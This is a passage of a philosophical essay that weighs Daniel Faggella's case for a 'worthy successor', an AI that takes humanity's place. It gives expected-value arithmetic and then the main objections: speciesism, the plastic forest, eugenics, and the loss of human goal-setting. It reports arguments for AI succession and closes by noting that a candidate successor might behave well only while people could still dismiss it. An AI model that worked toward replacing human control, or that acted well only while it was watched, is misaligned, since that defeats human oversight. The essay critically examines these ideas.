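Suppose a human future is worth 100 and an AI future 1,000, and ignore discounting. Succession scores 1,000λ, which beats 100 only if λ is above 0.1. If the AI has a good of its own only if it is sentient, and the probability of that is p, succession scores 1,000λp on average, and λp has to exceed 0.1. Two people could agree that a sentient machine counts as much as a human, so that λ is 1, and still disagree about succession because they disagree about a fact, whether the AI is likely to be sentient. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent would score succession at 50 and keep humans in charge, while someone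 who puts it at 20 per cent would score it at 200 and favour succession. Someone who sets λ at 0 would keep humans in charge whatever the probability, even if the AI future were worth a billion.

The example assumes that one side gets everything. If humans stayed in charge and the AIs they controlled could still reach a good of 400, the human option would be worth 100 + 400λp, and succession would be worth more only if λp were above about 0.17. Discounting matters even more. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the formula multiplies a benefit a thousand years away by about one ten-trillionth, so Faggella's galaxies count for almost nothing unless the rate r is close to zero.

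The formula has no term for rights or consent, so a conquest would get the same score as a handover approved by every living person if both led to the same amounts of good. It also uses a single λ for a whole society, though people disagree deeply about it, and doesn't specify whose to use. Faggella's test is whether "you" would gladly prefer the successor, but one person can't give permission on behalf of eight billion others.

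The formula, as written, also doesn't show the value of waiting before an irreversible step. If λ is 1 and p is 0.3, handing over now is worth 300 on average, three times the human future. Suppose that waiting a century would reduce the AI future's value by 1 per cent, to 990, but reveal whether the AI was sentient. People could then hand over if it was, and stay in charge if it wasn't, for a value of 100. Waiting would be worth 0.3 × 990 + 0.7 × 100, or 367, on average. So even someone who gives an AI's good full weight should prefer to wait, as long as the century produces a test for sentience.

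## What objections has the idea met, and how strong are they?

Most of Faggella's critics reject a premise of his argument, such as the claim that consciousness matters more than the species that carries it, or the assumption that anyone can say which qualities a better successor would have more of. Few go on to put numbers on an AI future.

### Does the argument need a cosmic goal?

Sigal Samuel, in her Vox article, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor, an AI ethicist at the University of Edinburgh, deny that the universe has a goal or that a trend creates a duty. The stars are slowly burning out, but nobody thinks we should speed that up. Likewise, even if life has been growing more intelligent for billions of years, nobody is obliged to help that continue.

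The trend is also less clear than it looks. The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams remarked in *The Human Prejudice* (2006) that if any evolutionary development is spectacular, it is the proliferation and diversification of insects. A line from the first cells through fish and humans to AGI looks like steady ascent partly because it leaves out other branches of evolution, such as beetles.

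Faggella invites this objection when he writes about the "purpose" of AGI. But his argument about the flame doesn't depend on where the universe is going. He argues that consciousness is valuable and that another carrier might take it further, and he cites the history of life as evidence that this is possible. His use of the word "worthy" also suggests that he doesn't believe in destiny. If the trend in the history of life set the standard, whatever came next would be worthy by definition, and he denies that. The objection is serious for people who would welcome any successor that evolution or the market produces, but it mostly doesn't apply to Faggella.

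Without a cosmic goal, Faggella can present "the flame matters more than the torch" only as somebody's value judgement. Williams held that there is no cosmic point of view, so human activities can matter only from a point of view like ours. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied that people who value consciousness or rationality above species don't need a cosmic order either, since they can appeal to what humans do value and to the badness of suffering. The philosopher Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, accepts that people can hold such values, but points out that the values then have no firmer foundation than an attachment to humanity has.

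Faggella is in the same position. He can say that he cares more about the growth of consciousness than about the human species, and invite others to agree. But to say that those who disagree are mistaken, he would need an account of value that doesn't depend on who is valuing. Savulescu thinks there is one, because he thinks the badness of suffering gives everyone a reason to act. Williams thought such reasons were left over from a religious picture of the world. Philosophers have long disagreed about this, and the case for a worthy successor won't settle it.

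### Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

When Page called Musk a speciesist, he assumed that a preference for humans is a prejudice. Williams defends that preference in his essay. He agreed that humans have no absolute importance, but held that they are more important to us, which is unsurprising because we are human. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help for that reason alone, without first asking how intelligent they are.

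A racist can also say "he's one of us". Williams answered that racists and sexists, once they had to justify themselves, gave further reasons, such as claims about the intellectual weakness of black people or women. People believed these false claims because they supported the system. "It's a human being" works as a reason without any such support. Williams admitted that favouring humans could still be a prejudice. Savulescu objected that the difference is accidental, since racists could also do without rationalisations. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that an accidental fact about people can still be a deep one. Savulescu has the stronger argument, because a racist who stopped giving reasons would be no less racist.

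Williams also imagined aliens, wiser and better than us, who conclude that the world would improve if they removed us. People who resisted could appeal to loyalty to their species, much as a cultural group may resist a more powerful one that wants to absorb it. He knew that group loyalty has produced lies and violence, but he thought loyalty to the species made sense and was nothing to be ashamed of.

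Peter Singer, the philosopher who made the word "speciesism" famous, would side with aliens in a conflict with humans. In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen said he didn't think he knew any utilitarians who would fight on the aliens' side. "Okay, you've just met one," Singer replied. He first described aliens who were wiser than us and gave full weight to human interests. When Cowen made them merely happier than humans, not necessarily wise, Singer still took their side, because their success would then mean more happiness overall. He said he had no particular loyalty to his species over the general good. He thought that sort of loyalty was for football teams, and here there was "everything at stake". When Cowen asked what he would do if there were no common measure of happiness between humans and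 aliens, Singer said he wouldn't know.

Singer was later a guest on Faggella's series, in The Trajectory's *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*. His answer to Cowen depends on the newcomers producing more happiness overall, a condition Faggella doesn't impose, so he is less of an ally than he seems. Faggella's two traits for a successor, consciousness and the capacity to keep growing, don't guarantee more happiness, and Faggella would give up a trillion years of bliss to free the hardware for something else. A consistent utilitarian might well reject such a successor.

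Nina Panickssery defends the human side more bluntly than Williams does. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she opposes succession because she prefers her own kind. She doesn't claim that biological bodies have special moral worth. Defenders of succession have replied that this reasoning defeats itself. If people may pursue goals simply because they have them, they argue, then AI engineers may build a successor because they want to, and the successor may take over because it wants to.

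That reply shows that a preference can't settle who should get their way when preferences conflict, but not that the preference is wrong. People who want incompatible things can still look for terms that others could accept, and eight billion people's claim to be consulted is stronger than a few thousand engineers' claim to act without consulting them.

Someone who rejects succession can still doubt that "our own kind" includes people in the distant future. They might feel no closer to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of machines, since both would probably be strange to us. But people don't usually love their grandchildren for being similar to them, and each generation can care about the next without knowing what the five-hundredth will be like.

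The charge of speciesism has another weakness when applied to a successor, which has no interests until someone builds it. The aliens in Williams's story exist, so ignoring their interests would wrong them, but people who decide not to build a successor aren't giving anyone's interests too little weight. An impartialist can answer that the loss of a wonderful future is bad even if no particular being suffers it. Singer's utilitarianism supports that answer, but many philosophers reject it, and it is a claim about the value of creating new beings, not about prejudice. The charge has more force once sentient AIs exist. Even then, as Grau's position shows, someone can hold that being human counts for something and leave open how much. Grau himself finds the case against factory farming "utterly convincing". Loyalty to humans may therefore justify refusing to hand over the world to sentient AIs,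 but it doesn't justify mistreating them.

### The plastic forest

Other critics accept for the sake of argument that people should make the world better, but ask what "better" means. In their example, a walker likes the real plants in a forest, and a "forest successionist" asks what exactly is good about them. The walker says that they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have insects living in them. The successionist then offers plastic plants and drones with more of every property on the list, and calls the walker backward for refusing. The walker's mistake was to accept that the list was complete. If people can't list everything they value in a forest, they are unlikely to be able to list everything they value in love or happiness, and a successor built to maximise such a list might lose whatever they left off.

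Scientific-sounding measures of value do no better. Suppose we value complexity, defined for a text as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so the shortest program for a million-character novel would be about a million bits long. A million characters typed at random, using 26 letters and a space, would almost always need about 4.75 million bits, which would make the gibberish nearly five times as valuable as the novel. If we valued entropy instead, the best universe would be a uniform gas, and if we valued its opposite, negentropy, the best would be one frozen at absolute zero.

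The critics say that Faggella escapes such absurdities only by inventing a quantity, "potentia", that nobody can calculate. The objection has some force, because potentia covers many different capacities and Faggella has given no rule for comparing them. If staying alive counts most, the ideal might be something like a very durable bacterium, and if power to act counts most, it might be an army. He can rule out both by also requiring a successor to be conscious and keep developing, but then those requirements exclude them, and it is no longer obvious what potentia adds.

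In his essay *Muses, not Sirens*, Faggella suggests that men could use virtual lovers as motivation to focus and work harder. Critics also object that this leaves little room for loving another person for their own sake. That is a fair challenge to a theory of what ultimately matters, although a man can value love both for itself and for what it does for his work.

One defence of the forest successionist is that the plastic forest is not a serious attempt at a better forest. Loggers have cut down 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods on the American West Coast, and an invasive fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut, so the forests people love are already poor versions of what grew there before. A better forest might have redwoods with walkways between them, fruit on the branches, glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night, and no mosquitoes, and plenty of people would be delighted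 with it.

This defence refutes the claim that improvement is impossible. But in the forest example, the person judging the new forest also liked the old one, and can leave if something is missing. If humanity is replaced, no human is left to judge the result. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought people can have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if something more valuable could replace it, as many people would keep an old family house that an architect could easily improve on. If he was right, there is still a reason to keep humanity even if a successor would be better.

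A sympathetic listener to the podcast offers another defence, without claiming to speak for Faggella. The listener doesn't think potentia belongs on the list of measures, and takes it to mean life growing more complex in a way that respects human individuality. On this reading, the series asks what kinds of process should shape the future, such as how decentralised power should be and how much openness to new experience there should be. It doesn't presuppose that AIs will replace people.

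That would be a more attractive project, and it suits the podcast guests who defend human-led futures. But it doesn't fit Faggella's definition, which explicitly puts the successor in humanity's place. The listener's answer is therefore a good defense of the podcast, but it leaves the objection to the essay unanswered.

### Does ranking beings lead to eugenics?

Samuel also charges that ranking beings by their worth leads to eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws with that aim. Samuel bases her charge on an exchange with Richard Sutton, which can't establish the charge against Faggella, though he still has to defend his own ranking.

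Faggella ranks beings by moral value. Sutner quotes him describing a successor that exceeds all of humanity in capability "and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" is troubling because it suggests that moral value follows from ability. If it does, the sentence gives no reason to apply the rule only to machines, and a brilliant adult would be worth more than a baby or a person with a severe learning disability.

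Williams saw the same danger in Singer's approach. Once people stop treating being human as enough, they have to substitute other properties, such as self-awareness or rationality, and check each individual for them. Singer and Helga Kuhse took this method as far as asking, in the title of an article, whether all seriously disabled infants should live. Equal human rights are easier to defend if being human is sufficient for having them.

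Faggella's best reply is to separate how much good a life contains from how others may treat whoever is living it. Singer makes this distinction for animals. He thinks a fulfilled human life probably contains more happiness than a cow's, but still holds that the cow's pain matters as much as similar pain in a human. Faggella could likewise say that a successor's existence would contain more value than ours, without implying that anyone may sterilise or neglect people who score low. He proposes no breeding programme, and his test compares a new kind of mind with humanity as a whole.

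So the charge of eugenics goes too far, but it does raise an awkward question about authority. Faggella wants the more valuable being to govern, a principle people don't accept among themselves. In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes, and few would support that now. Faggella might answer that the gap between a successor and a human would be much wider than any gap between two people, more like the one between a parent and a small child. But parents are supposed to use their authority for the child's benefit and give it up when the child is grown.

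### Where the idea comes from

Another criticism concerns why the idea appeals to people rather than whether the argument for it is sound. On this account, people who build advanced AI are under considerable psychological strain. They know the case that AI could be catastrophic, but they are speeding up its development and want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad about becoming obsolete, afraid of extinction, and anxious to be on the winning side of history. Most of them grew up believing that technological progress makes life better. Seeing AI as humanity's noble heir relieves all these tensions, so the idea could spread through the industry whether or not it is true. That might explain some of the AI lab staff's interest in Faggella's symposia.

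A belief's origin doesn't refute it. A proof can be valid even if someone accepts it because it flatters them. The other side's beliefs can also be explained this way. Cowen has suggested that people enjoy believing in catastrophic AI risk because it makes them feel they know an enormously important secret. If such explanations discredited a view, they would discredit both.

If the account is right, AI engineers would find succession comforting whether or not it was a good idea, so their enthusiasm is very weak evidence that it is one. But the account is still mostly conjecture. A survey could check one implication, that successionist views should be more common among people who work closer to the most advanced systems. Even a clear result would be ambiguous, though, because those people also know more about what the systems can do.

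Faggella's version is less comforting than most because he tells the people building AI that they are likely to end humanity's rule, that the first strong system probably won't deserve to inherit it, and that slowing down would be wise. It still gives them a flattering role as the makers of whatever comes after us. An engineer drawn to the idea for that reason could test the argument by asking whether it is as convincing if another company builds the successor.

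### Giving up the ability to set goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who can't control the weather is still in control of feeding a family if the harvest usually comes in. By the same reasoning, people might still run their own lives and communities even if they couldn't give orders to a far more intelligent AI. So even if Faggella is right to doubt that humans could command such an AI, it doesn't follow that they would lose control in this sense. That would depend on what the AI did and how much freedom it left them.

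Faggella's proposal goes further than living alongside such a mind, because the successor would set the goals for life as a whole. The paper treats the spread of ideas like this as a danger in itself. It distinguishes his nuanced position from more extreme ones, such as Way of the Future, an attempt in 2015 to found a religion around an AI godhead, but it warns that an ideology in which humanity gives up setting goals could soon gain ground. It recommends changing humanity's goals slowly enough to verify that the new ones benefit humanity as a whole. As one example, it says that Christianity began to flourish in third-century Rome after Christians cared for plague victims whom others had left for dead, and people could see that more of them survived.

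Faggella does not object to going slowly, but he could fairly object to the requirement that a change of goals benefit humanity. Under that requirement, a successor whose value lies in its own experience fails before anyone has examined it, even though the dispute is about whether that kind of value should count.

The advice about verification applies whichever standard is used. Romans could watch how their Christian neighbours behaved before deciding whether to join them, but nobody could watch a completed handover before deciding whether to go through with it. The paper recommends that organisations give AI systems more responsibility in small steps and demote them when they do worse than whatever they replaced. People could try out a possible successor in the same way, by letting it run a city or a settlement on the Moon. But the candidate would have a reason to behave well while people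 could still dismiss it, so the trial would reveal little about what it would do once they couldn't.
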